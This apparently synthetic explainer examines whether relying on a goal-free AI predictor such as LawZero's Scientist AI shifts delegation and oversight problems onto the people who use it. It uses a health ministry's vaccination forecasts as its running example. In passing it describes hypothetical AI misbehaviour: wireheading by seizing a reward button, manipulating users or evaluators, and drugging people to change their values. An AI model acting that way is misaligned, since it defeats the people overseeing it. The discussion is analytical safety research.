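# Delegating judgment to an AI predictor that has no goals: which trust and value problems pass to the people who rely on it

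## The delegation problem and the predictor that has no goals

Robust delegation is the problem of handing work to something more capable than oneself and having it still serve one's aims. The term comes from theoretical research on artificial intelligence, where the work usually goes to a second agent, a system that chooses its actions to reach its goals. Other researchers want to build AI systems that have no goals. Such a system is a predictor, which returns probabilities for statements and is not trained to bring about any outcome. It doesn't start projects or build other systems. But someone still relies on its answers, and that person or group is called the principal.

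Suppose a health ministry has a predictor of this kind. In September its officials must decide when to start the winter vaccination campaign. They ask how likely the hospitals are to run out of beds in January, and the predictor gives 12 percent if the campaign starts in October and 31 percent if it starts in December. The ministry's own epidemiologists would have guessed about 20 percent in both cases. They cannot retrace the calculation, which draws on more data than any of them could read. The ministry starts in October, closes some clinics to free the nurses, and consults the predictor again the next year. The predictor did not choose October and had no stake in the choice, but the officials would not have settled on October without it. The question is whether the delegation problem has gone or the ministry now has it.

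### Robust delegation

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) considers agents that are part of the world they try to change. Because the world is bigger than the agent, the agent and its thinking may be inadequate for its goals. But the agent is made of parts, so it can improve by learning and growing, making successor agents, or making tools. The difficulty arises because these are worth doing only if the result is more capable than what the agent had before.

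Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party acts for another whose interests it may not share. Demski and Garrabrant describe an unusual version in which an initial agent wants to create a successor that robustly optimizes the initial agent's goals. Each has all the power in a different sense, the initial agent because it decides exactly what the successor will look like, and the successor because it is much more intelligent.

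Demski and Garrabrant give three instances of the delegation problem. In the AI alignment problem, people build an AI system and need to trust it to help with human goals. In the tiling problem, an agent needs to trust its future selves, which will have learned things it does not know, to keep helping with its present goals. The third is a harder form of tiling, in which an AI system builds another AI system that is more intelligent than itself but must still be trustworthy and helpful. They treat all three as one problem because an agent inside the world has no privileged access to its future self, which is just another part of the environment. *Robust Delegation*, the plainer version that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published online in 2018, also compares the problem to royal succession and to setting up an organisation that should keep to its original purpose over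 time.

Delegation is hard for two reasons. An agent that cannot write out exactly what it wants can hardly guarantee that a successor will help it get that. And delegation saves work only if the successor has some autonomy to use knowledge and skills that the first agent lacks. Demski and Garrabrant consider the danger of a malicious successor less fundamental than the fact that nobody can yet say what it means for a successor not to be malicious. The successor's task looks no easier. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to helping a toddler optimize its goals. The toddler may be too irrational to count as optimizing anything, and a helper can make it seem to want almost anything by choosing how to set up the questions.

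That list of improvements includes tools as well as successors. The ministry has not built a successor in the ordinary sense, but it has acquired a tool more capable than itself, and Demski and Garrabrant name making a powerful tool as one of the settings in which the problem arises. But their statement of the aim does not fit a tool that optimizes nothing. The definition alone therefore does not settle whether the problem covers the ministry's case, so we have to look at the smaller problems that make up the large one.

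*Vingean reflection* is trust in a more capable mind's decisions without the ability to predict them in detail. Someone visiting a new city plans the drive but not every step, and trusts their later self to work out the rest. Standard Bayesian decision theory can't represent this kind of trust because it assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If such a reasoner knows that its later self will act rationally, it also knows what that self will do. Attempts to drop this assumption run into two problems. Agents that trust their successors because they trust the output of their own reasoning are inconsistent, a difficulty that stems from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Agents that trust their successors without any reason can put off a task forever, since a later self could always do it. Demski and Garrabrant report positive results only for limited decision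 procedures, such as agents that aim for a "good enough" threshold.

*Value loading* means getting what the principal wants into whatever selects actions. An agent that delegates to its own future self can hope that its goals carry over, while an agent that constructs a new system has to build them in. This is hard because people do not fully know what they want, and optimization amplifies slight differences between what they say they want and what they really want. If the ministry asked a system to minimise deaths this winter, the request would leave out the postponed operations and the closed clinics.

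That amplifying effect is *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. A measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people or systems optimize the measure. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms. In the regressional form, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so a coach who picks basketball players by height alone will find them less good than the general trend would lead him to expect. In the extremal form, harder selection can push into a range where the correlation no longer holds. In the causal form, someone mistakes a correlation for a cause, like a man who carries an umbrella to make it rain. In the adversarial form, an intelligent party manipulates the measure on purpose.

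*Stable pointers to value* refer indirectly to what someone values without giving an agent a reason to tamper with it. Suppose that programmers press a button whenever a learning system does something they like, and that the system learns to maximise button presses. A sufficiently capable system does best by taking control of the button, which researchers call wireheading. Daniel Dewey proposed agents that evaluate each plan's expected outcome with their current utility function, which gives a low score to plans to tamper with it. This prevents wireheading, but somebody still has to specify the function. If the agent learns it from people, it may do well by changing the people. Demski and Garrabrant write that "anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." The agent might, for instance, give people a drug that makes them care only about the drug.

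### The Scientist AI design

A predictor seems to avoid much of this, and Scientist AI is a detailed proposal for one. It comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces the dangers of present systems to "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that may not show in a system's stated answers. The paper attributes this agency to two stages of training. Language models first learn to imitate human text and, plausibly, human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward the models for answers that evaluators approve of, and so for influencing the evaluators. Bengio and colleagues want to keep the ability to forecast what agents will do and what actions will cause, without making the forecaster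 an agent that shapes its forecasts to influence events.

The design has three stages. In the first, software turns raw sources into records and marks each one as a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are direct measurements, outputs of computations or proven statements. Everything else is recorded as a communication act, "someone claimed x", with its source, venue and date. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society, which states on its web page that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The software records only that the Society stated this in 2025. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes a true statement when it is recorded as something a particular speaker said.

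Suppose a vaccine maker announces that its product halves hospital admissions. If the dataset stored the announcement as a fact, the claim would be taken as true, but stored as a communication act, the announcement is only evidence for the claim. To use invented numbers, let the claim have a prior probability of 0.5, and let a maker issue such an announcement with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives the claim a probability of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. Hospital counts that are four times as likely if the claim is true would raise the odds from 1.5 to 6, a probability of about 0.86.

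For this to work, the predictor must treat the truth of a claim as a separate variable from the fact that people make the claim. The design therefore requires training to include a claim's truth among the possible explanations of any record that reports it. Bengio and colleagues expect factual explanations to prevail, because a single fact about a chemical compound can explain what many authors wrote. But a widely shared error can also explain much of what people write. The researchers class their expectation as an assumption and suggest ways to test it, such as using pairs of queries that are identical except that one is about a fact and the other is about what someone said.

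In the second stage, developers train the predictor on these records. A query consists of a statement *y* and a context *x*, and the predictor returns a number Q(*y* | *x*). The target of training is the posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and a body of data by Bayes' rule:

P_n(*y* | *x*) = P_0(*y* | *x*, D_n)

Here P_0 is the prior, a broad distribution over causal models of the world that favours those with short descriptions, and D_n is the fixed dataset of *n* records. The training objective is zero when Q equals P_n on every query and positive otherwise. The predictor is also stateless, meaning that its answer depends only on the current query and it keeps no memory between queries. A companion component, the Explainer, can propose intermediate statements, much as a mathematician sketches a proof before judging a conjecture. The predictor assigns probabilities to these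 statements and averages over them. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting answers honest in the narrow sense that the prior, the kind of model and the data determine them, without any preference about their effects. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are thin, the prior is bad or the computation is insufficient.

The third stage connects the predictor to the world through a scaffold, explicit code that decides which queries to make and which answers to release. The scaffold includes a guardrail that estimates how much releasing an answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the probability of a harm event. If the increase is too large, the guardrail withholds the answer. People describe the harm event in words and set the limit. The harm estimates come from the same kind of predictor as the answers, so the guardrail is only as reliable as the predictor's estimates of harm.

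The scaffold also has to handle forecasts that change the outcome they predict. Suppose the ministry publishes its forecast of a bed shortage, and people become more careful the higher the figure is, so that the true probability is 0.5 minus a quarter of the published one. Publishing 0.5 would make the true probability 0.375, but publishing 0.4 would make it 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so that forecast would be accurate. In other cases, such as self-fulfilling prophecies, several figures may each prove accurate if published. The scaffold then selects one by criteria that its designers must write down and audit.

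A scaffold may also do far more than relay answers. *AI Safety* (2026) places the predictor inside a wider set of safety controls. It describes a scaffold that receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, such as deploying a software patch, while the predictor estimates the consequences of those actions. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system can be an agent even though the predictor inside it is not.

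### Consequence-invariant training

Training adjusts a system step by step to improve a score, and developers then keep the version they judge best. Consequence-invariant training excludes the effects of a predictor's deployed answers from both the score and the developers' choice.

The rule also excludes practices that look innocent, such as waiting until the winter is over and keeping whichever version of the predictor gave the ministry forecasts that came true most often. A forecast can come true because it was well founded or because it moved people to make it true. Selecting by results doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it favours predictors that steer the world toward what they predicted. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid developers to choose among versions by errors measured after deployment. Developers may add the winter's events to a later, larger dataset as ordinary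 records for a new round of training, but may not use them in the current round. The predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers. Training penalises it for forecasting those consequences badly, but never for bringing about the wrong ones.

They also state the idea mathematically. Let σ be a relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and every prior probability unchanged, such as one that swaps heads and tails in all future coin tosses. A predictor is consequence-invariant if Q(*y* | *x*) = Q(σ*y* | σ*x*) for every such σ, so that it doesn't favour one future over an equally probable counterpart. The exact posterior provably has this property. A half-trained predictor will almost certainly lack it because its errors are asymmetric. The requirement therefore applies to the training process, which must treat a predictor and its relabelled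 version alike.

In one example from Bengio and colleagues, a marker on a number line moves one step left or right at each tick. The predictor publishes the probability of a step to the right, and any figure it publishes between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true probability. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so a series of accurate forecasts could move the marker to any point. Mirror symmetry removes most of these patterns. If an invariant predictor gives 0.7 at position 3, it must give 0.3 at position −3. It therefore cannot drive the marker to position 5 from both places, because that would take a figure above 0.5 at each. A steady pull toward position 0 remains possible, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap. They add that the protection grows with the number of symmetries that apply to the event in question, but they do not analyse how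 many there are in realistic cases. An outsider also cannot easily check whether a predictor is invariant by watching its answers.

### The safety argument and its standing

The remaining worry is that training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its use behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the harm event, as the posterior P_n assesses them, by more than a set limit over constant silence. Their main theorem bounds the probability of ending up with one:

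probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

We can interpret the second factor by sorting randomly initialised predictors into bands by their score on the training objective. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C_bad is the most by which training can multiply that share. If no band had more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and training multiplied that share by at most a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million.

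The result then depends on whether the two factors are small. The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical turns for each of 100 users. If each misjudgment had a probability of 1 in 100 and all were independent, the whole pattern would have a probability of 10^−20,000. They offer this figure as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But errors in a trained system often share a cause. A single wrong belief about how vulnerable people respond to flattery could make all 10,000 judgments wrong, and the probability would then be closer to 1 in 100. Bengio and colleagues allow for this in their appendix, where they note that harmful deviations can stop being rare when they lie along directions in which the training objective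 barely changes.

The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence-invariant training, which gives no direct signal toward dangerous predictors. This makes a small value plausible, but the theorem assumes a bound on this factor, and the rest of the proof is short algebra. Neither factor can be computed directly in practice. Experimenters could refute a claim that dangerous predictors are rare by finding many of them in one band, but Bengio and colleagues concede that such searches cannot certify the claim.

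The Scientist AI paper describes its arguments as semi-formal, and Scientist AI is so far a specification. The paper lists requirements for the software that separates facts from claims but gives no finished algorithm. The accuracy claims hold in the limit of large data and computation, and most of the empirical testing has yet to be done. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise calls the case "not an absolute guarantee" and excludes deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes and larger agentic systems from it.

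Later coverage still describes a system under construction. The Canadian and German governments have backed LawZero with 300 million Canadian dollars, which it plans to spend on research staff and computing infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable magazine article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. For now, evidence about how relying on such a predictor affects people has to come from theorems about idealised forecasters and from experiments with forecasting tools and language models already in use.

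## Which parts of the problem leave the machine and which pass to people

Long before Scientist AI, people disagreed about whether a machine without goals would eliminate the delegation problem or just move it elsewhere. Both views developed in a 2012 dispute about "tool AI".

### The dispute over tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. In one part, which a forum user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he objected that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the driver the best one. He argued that Google Maps has no quantity of its own to maximise and so no reason to trick the driver, who can always ask for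 another route.

*Tools versus agents*, an early forum reply, quotes his definitions of the two kinds of program. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while an agent carries out the action. Asked to prevent human suffering, such a program might come up with two plans, one to cure all diseases and one to kill everyone. A tool would only display the plans, and the user could reject the one to kill everyone.

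Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Karnofsky had sketched a program that works out what the user wants, predicts the outcome of every possible action and reports the best one. Yudkowsky said the sketch left four parts unexplained: understanding the user's wishes, predicting consequences, finding a good plan without checking every possible one, and explaining the plan to the user. An agent needs most of these too, so he expected tools and agents to look much more alike inside than outside.

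Yudkowsky found the explanation especially troublesome. A planner might name a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and the user would have to take the answer on faith because no human could verify that the protein folds as claimed. Designers could respond by making the program prefer plans that the user understands and whose predicted results come true. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader to show how this might go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that he will certainly die soon. The patient then kills himself, which makes the forecast accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

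Yudkowsky also admitted that he could not yet say precisely what people gain when a human approves a machine's suggestion. The question is still open, and much of the case for a predictor depends on the answer.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) examined tools and oracles, which are confined systems that only answer questions. According to the summary in Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Bostrom grants that people could confine an oracle fairly easily and check some of its answers with little effort. But he warns that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easier questions, or change the world to make it more predictable. People could also misuse an oracle that was safe in itself, as long as its answers were good. Manipulation would require the oracle to have some stake in answering well, but misuse would not.

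The Scientist AI design addresses part of the objection in Yudkowsky's reply. Karnofsky's tool searched for the best action, so somebody had to build the user's wishes into it. The Scientist AI predictor predicts consequences without searching for the best action, and the Explainer contributes to the explanation. The scaffold or people must still work out what the user wants and find a plan. The design also blocks the route to the fatal answer about the disease, because the posterior determines each answer and nobody selects answers for their effect on the patient.

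But experience since 2012 has also weakened Karnofsky's position. He could assume from the software's design that it had no motivations if nobody had given it any. Gwern considered the possibility that a tool might start to plan like an agent mostly theoretical, until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. Bengio and colleagues put many requirements on data and training because of the same worry about imitation. Developers now have to ensure that a predictor has no goals and argue that it has none.

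Other researchers questioned whether advanced AI has to resemble a single mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of it as a range of services. He pointed out that the usual picture of a rational agent with one utility function began as an idealised model of human decision makers.

### Diverging interests and unequal knowledge

A ministry that hires a consultant has to worry that the consultant wants something else, perhaps another contract. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that principal-agent theory assumes interests may diverge in this way. Under the theory, the principal therefore lists the actions the agent may take, demands reports and sets limits that make deviations visible. For AI agents, the paper replaces diverging interests with dispositions that have drifted from what the principal set out to do.

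If its training works as intended, the predictor should have no preference for an October campaign and no project of its own that would suffer if the officials chose December. On this argument, delegation disappears because the predictor has no aims that could conflict with the ministry's and the officials still make every decision.

But principal-agent theory also rests on unequal knowledge, and that inequality remains even when the predictor has no goals. The ministry uses the predictor because it draws on more data than the officials could read. A consultant with no interest in the outcome can still mislead a client who asks the wrong question or misunderstands the answer, and the client may not notice.

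Similarly, two of the three instances of the delegation problem no longer arise, because they require an AI system to delegate and the predictor delegates nothing. The third, in which people delegate to an AI system, remains. MIRI observes that the helper must in some sense be bigger than the one it helps, which seems to imply that the latter cannot supervise it very well. Taking away the helper's goals removes one reason to supervise it, but it doesn't make people better at supervising.

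### The parts one by one

The two cases therefore apply to different parts of the problem. The table assumes that training produces the predictor that its designers intend.

| Part of the problem | Does the predictor face it? | Does a person now face it? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting a future self | No | Yes, with each new version | The predictor has no continuing project, but people have to decide whether to rely on its replacement |
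| Building a successor | No | Yes | Developers build the next system, perhaps with the predictor's advice |
| Holding the right values | No, though it must interpret the words that express them | Yes | Probabilities do not rank outcomes, so people or their code must |
| Resisting Goodhart's law | Partly | Yes | Training only approximates the posterior, and people may select plans by their scores |
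| Tampering with the source of value | No | Yes, in a different form | Deployed answers earn the predictor nothing, but people can alter the harm event or its limit |

The predictor answers each query separately, so it has no later self to trust. But the ministry faces a similar problem when it switches to a newer version of the predictor. Suppose next year's version, trained on a larger dataset, gives 20 percent where this year's gave 12 percent for the same question about the same winter. The new records may justify the change, or the new training may have gone worse. The officials can't find out which by redoing the calculation. Like an agent that has to trust its later self because that self will know more, they need a reason to trust the new answer other than checking it themselves.

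*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes using Scientist AI to help human scientists, to act as a guardrail for AI agents, and to help build still more intelligent AI. The last use brings back the problem of successors. It resembles the hardest instance of the delegation problem, except that developers, rather than the AI, decide whether to trust the successor. They would rely largely on the predictor's estimates to decide, and the successor may inherit more from the predictor than they intended.

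A predictor lets people apply their values without first spelling them out. An agent needs its principal's values before it acts, in a form that covers cases nobody foresaw. With a predictor, an official can compare two forecasts using values he could never write down, such as a feeling that closing a village's only clinic is worse than closing one of five in a city. This advantage shrinks as the options multiply. If the ministry considers ten thousand combinations of dates, sites and age groups, nobody can compare the forecasts by hand, so someone has to write the values into a rule that scores them.

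The problem described by Goodhart's law remains partly in the predictor. MIRI notes that a Bayesian estimate avoids the regressional form in principle, because it already allows for noise in the measure. Scientist AI is designed to produce such an estimate. But MIRI adds that Bayesian estimates are often impossible to compute and are reliable only if the prior reflects the world well enough. A real predictor will therefore make errors, and their effect depends on how people use it. An official who compares two dates selects only weakly among these errors, while a program that scores ten thousand plans and keeps the best will tend to pick plans that the predictor overrates.

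The risk of tampering passes entirely from the predictor to the people around it. The predictor gains nothing from its deployed answers, so it has no reason to tamper, but the people have motives. A minister who has promised an October start could narrow the harm event from "patients suffer because clinics closed" to "patients die because clinics closed". The guardrail might then release an answer that it would have withheld under the old wording. Better training could not have prevented this, because the predictor would have answered both questions honestly.

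### What the safety argument excludes

Bengio and colleagues limit their safety argument to misalignment that arises within the predictor. They leave out misuse, honest mistakes and agents built on the predictor, which cover much of what could go wrong at the ministry.

Misuse can do more harm as the predictor becomes more accurate. For example, an extortionist might ask which hospital would pay a ransom soonest. A guardrail could withhold the answer, but only if the harm event is defined to include extortion and he cannot run the predictor without the guardrail. The theorem about dangerous predictors does not apply here, because this predictor is honest.

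An honest mistake can be just as bad for hospital patients. Suppose a new strain of influenza is spreading and the dataset contains no trace of it. The predictor puts the probability of a bed shortage at 12 percent, while someone who knew of the strain would put it at 35 percent. The theorem uses the posterior to assess danger, and the posterior rests on the same dataset, so a hazard that left no trace in the data does not count as one. Bengio and colleagues say that whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards is a separate question, which their theorems do not settle. They also set aside the possibility that someone engineers the prior or the data collection so that an honest posterior leads to harm.

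Bengio and colleagues also assume in their analysis of the guardrail that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, as it is when nothing happens without one. But the ministry has to pick a date either way. If the guardrail withholds the forecast, the officials may rely on their own guess and choose December. The researchers say that situations where withholding an answer is also risky need a separate analysis.

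Small risks can also accumulate. The guardrail checks one answer at a time and measures how much it would raise the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of the harm event. Suppose each released answer raises them by 0.01, just within the limit, and the increases add up. After 300 answers the log-odds have risen by 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20 and turns a risk of 1 percent into one of about 17 percent. Bengio and colleagues require anyone who deploys the system to establish how the increases combine, and suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers. Somebody at the ministry then has to set that budget and track how much of it has been used.

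They also leave open whether the guarantee still holds when several predictors interact, which might happen if hospitals, insurers and the ministry each consulted their own. *AI Safety* therefore calls for independent verification and operational controls across the whole system.

### The chess classifier

Excluding agents seems reasonable if we can tell a predictor from an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contrasts a program that plays chess, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier, which has no such preference. A commenter in the forum discussion of the paper doubted that we can make this distinction, because it would be easy to train a classifier that grades chess moves by quality. If we call its outputs "moves", the classifier becomes a player without any change to the model.

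Suppose the classifier estimates the chance that a strong player would win after each of three legal moves, and gives 0.62, 0.55 and 0.20. A few lines of code can list the legal moves, get the classifier's estimate for each and play the move with the highest. If the code repeats this every turn, it plays chess, and does so well if the estimates are good. The objection is therefore right about the combination, because a classifier without goals and a loop too simple to have any can together pursue victory competently.

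It doesn't follow that the classifier was an agent. Another commenter, defending the proposal, argued that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes even when people try to prevent them. An agent's outputs would therefore change if people planned to respond differently. An oracle's outputs are selected by a criterion such as truth, so they would stay the same and a different response would lead to a different outcome. By this test, the classifier in the chess example behaves like an oracle. If a programmer changes the code to play the lowest-scoring move, the combination plays to lose, but the classifier still gives 0.62, 0.55 and 0.20. An agent that wanted to win and knew of the change would reverse its scores.

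The test gets harder when the forecast itself affects the outcome, a case that this commenter set aside. A published 10 percent risk of a bed shortage might keep the public calm and prove accurate, while a published 60 percent might send worried people to the hospitals and also prove accurate. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that the choice between such forecasts falls to the scaffold, since accuracy can't settle it. Whoever writes the scaffold's rule is therefore deciding which of the two risks the public will face.

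In the forum debate, the defender also ranked training methods by how strongly they reward outcomes. At one end is a system that learns from a company's share price over several years, and at the other is a system whose objective depends only on its outputs. The defender thought dangerous agents were much more likely at the first end. A third participant pointed out that methods at the safer end may need more computing power to reach the same ability, and that the extra computing power may bring some agency back. Nobody in the discussion could say whether this would outweigh the gain in safety.

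Definitions of agency don't settle the question because they differ. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) calls an oracle agentic if it directs its own work toward a goal or has access to an environment. The chess classifier meets neither condition until someone adds the code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts any question-answering machine that interacts with a persistent world as an agent whose actions are text, though one with less control over events. By that definition, the ministry's predictor is already a weak agent.

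For delegation, it is more useful to ask where the goal is and who can change it. The predictor, the scaffold and the officials together form a system that pursues a winter without a bed shortage. If the officials misstate that goal, the system will pursue the misstated version with all the predictor's competence. The goal is in the system's code and the minutes of the ministry's meetings, whereas the goal of an agent trained on outcomes may be in its learned weights, where nobody can read it.

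Bengio and colleagues separate the question of who acts from that of which component must remain honest and free of goals. They place any agency in explicit, audited code or in human processes. The system may still search databases or run simulations, but only to reduce the error on the current query, and the predictor may receive the results only as information.

The answer makes the goal visible, but seeing the goal doesn't always let an auditor predict what the system will do. An auditor of the chess program would find a few plain lines of code that play the highest-scoring move. She could confirm that they contain nothing sinister and still not know what the program will play next. She would have to trust the scores, which puts her back in the position of someone who relies on a more capable mind.

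It may also be hard to avoid building such a system. The critic in the forum thought people could easily create an agent by accident once an oracle's answers affect the world in any consistent way, even without feedback. Another participant imagined people asking an oracle what code to put into a robot and then installing it. A human can play the same role as the code. If an official always chooses the date with the lowest predicted shortage, a short program could replace him without changing any decisions. He makes a difference only if he sometimes chooses another date for reasons the score leaves out.

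### The pressure to stop reviewing answers

That takes time, which is scarce. Suppose the ministry uses the predictor to send ambulances to hospitals with free beds. A forecast takes one minute and the official's review takes nine. Making the forecast instant would cut the total from ten minutes to nine, while dropping the review would cut it to one. Gwern makes this argument with Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from speeding up one step of a process by the time the other steps take. As the machine gets faster, the human accounts for more of the remaining delay. If a human accounts for half of the delay, no improvement in the machine can make the whole process more than twice as fast.

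Human review may also stop improving the results. Gwern describes the history of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the computer proposed moves and the human picked among them. By about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

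Chess is a favourable case for removing people because the rules make winning the goal. At the ministry, the official who reviews a forecast checks it for errors and also weighs the village clinic against the city clinic. If he is removed, that judgment is lost unless someone has written it into the code. Comparing error rates with and without review would not show this loss.

People often stop reviewing a tool's answers without ever deciding to. Gwern expects them to check the answers less as they use and trust the tool more, until they follow its answers without thinking. He uses Karnofsky's own example of route planners, which only give advice. Many drivers follow that advice, and their combined choices can make traffic in an area much worse. Each driver is still free to take another road, but that makes little difference if hardly anyone does.

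*From AGI to ASI* grants that AI may not need to be an agent to surpass human performance, but predicts that the most influential systems will be fully autonomous because of economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight. Bengio and colleagues had described the same tendency towards autonomy in 2025, attributing it to competition between companies for profit and between states for military advantage. They see global coordination as the only solution, and hope it will be easier to achieve if people can get many of the benefits of AI from safer designs.

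That hope is plausible for the choice between building agents and building predictors, but it offers less protection once a predictor is in use. A hospital company that lets the predictor's scores assign patients directly will be faster than one that keeps reviewers, and it can do this without retraining the predictor or giving it any goals. Gwern argues that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from and how to use their computing power. Bengio and colleagues allow a learned component to choose sources of information, as long as it is judged by how much it improves the approximation of the posterior. Experiments would have to show how much of the agents' advantage in ability this recovers, but the company without reviewers would be faster even if it recovered all of it.

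*Minimal Oversight* (2026) models a delegation with a principal, an agent and a corrector who reviews some of the agent's outputs. The model has separate success rates for the outputs before correction and for what the system finally delivers. An organisation should use the first rate to decide where it can safely drop review, because the second also reflects the corrector's diligence. Suppose that 100 of the predictor's 1,000 ambulance recommendations are wrong and the officials catch 80 of them. The ministry sees a success rate of 98 percent and may conclude that review is a waste of time. Without the officials, the rate would be 90 percent, and five times as many ambulances would go to the wrong hospital.

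## When a person can trust a predictor that knows more than they do

The ministry's officials can catch the error when an ambulance is about to go to a full hospital, but they can't check a forecast of bed shortages in January the same way. If they could work out the probability of a shortage themselves, they would not need the predictor.

Some answers are easier to check than to find. If the predictor assigns a high probability to a mathematical statement and someone obtains a formal proof, a simple program can verify every step, so nobody has to trust the predictor. Forecasts can't be checked this way. The ministry chose an October start, so it will see whether the beds run out after that, but it will never see what would have happened with a December start, and no outcome will confirm or refute the 31 percent figure that helped to decide the matter.

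### Why proof is the wrong standard

Early research on this problem asked whether an agent could prove that a more capable successor would behave well. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the main difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, in 2013. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove from its axioms that an action is safe, and it wants to build a successor with the same rule, the same axioms and more computing power. The agent can't list the successor's future actions, so it would have to argue in general terms that the successor acts only when it has proved an action safe, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that its actions will therefore be safe.

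The trouble lies in the step from "proved" to "true". Write □φ for "the axioms prove φ". Löb's theorem applies to any system of axioms strong enough to describe its own proofs:

if the axioms prove □φ → φ, then they prove φ.

An agent that accepted the step for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. It can avoid this by giving its successor weaker axioms, which its own axioms can prove sound. But that successor then has to give its own successor even weaker axioms, so an agent that starts with finite strength can have only a limited number of successors.

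The procrastination paradox affects agents that trust their successors too easily. Suppose an agent has to ensure that someone eventually presses a button, but would rather not do it today. Tomorrow's version of the agent will have the same goal and reason in the same way, so the agent leaves the button for that version to press. Every later version does the same, and nobody ever presses the button. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares discussed this paradox in a 2015 paper on Vingean reflection.

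The Löbian obstacle hardly affects the ministry, because its officials only need good grounds to expect the predictor's probabilities to serve them better than their own. Evidence can supply such grounds without proving the predictor's soundness from axioms that the officials share with it. A related problem would arise if they asked the predictor how likely it is to be reliable. That probability would come from the same computation as its other answers, so an unreliable predictor might give a high figure too.

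Procrastination is the more realistic danger. This year's officials may skip an audit of the predictor because they expect next year's officials to do one, and next year's may reason the same way. The formal paradox arises only if the series of successors is endless, so the ministry can avoid it by setting a deadline. If the audit must be complete before the October campaign, the last officials to serve before then cannot leave it to their successors.

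### Letting the predictor's probabilities decide

Philosophers study trust without proof under the name of deference, which means adopting another's probabilities, or letting them settle one's choice, in place of one's own judgment. Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle of this kind in 1984 for a person's own future opinions, and Haim Gaifman proposed one in 1988 for experts. The general form is known as Reflection:

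π(· | P = ρ) = ρ

Here π is the person's probabilities, P is the expert's probabilities, whatever they turn out to be, and ρ is one particular set of probabilities the expert might have. If the officials learn that the predictor gives a bed shortage a 12 percent chance, Reflection requires them to give it a 12 percent chance too.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) points out that a person can't defer to an expert by always adopting its probabilities if the expert may be modest, meaning less than certain that its own opinions are the ones to trust. Suppose the predictor gives a severe influenza winter a probability of 0.9 if the winter will in fact be severe and 0.2 if it will be mild. An official who knows this pattern and hears 0.9 can infer that the winter will be severe, so his own probability should be 1 rather than 0.9. The predictor's figure is lower because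 the predictor doesn't take into account what its own answer reveals.

One repair, called New Reflection, has the person adopt the probabilities that the expert would have after learning its own opinions. This condition is too weak to justify trust. Suppose a predictor gives a severe winter a probability of 0.2 when the winter will be severe and 0.8 when it will be mild. If the predictor learned that it had given 0.2, it would conclude that the winter will be severe, and so would the officials. They satisfy New Reflection even though they know that the predictor's forecasts always favor the wrong outcome.

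Dorst and colleagues start from decisions instead. A person *values* an expert if, for every decision, they expect to do at least as well by letting the expert's probabilities choose as by picking any one option themselves. The expert chooses whichever option has the highest expected utility by its own probabilities. The corresponding condition on the person's opinions is *total trust*:

E_π(X | E_P(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t.

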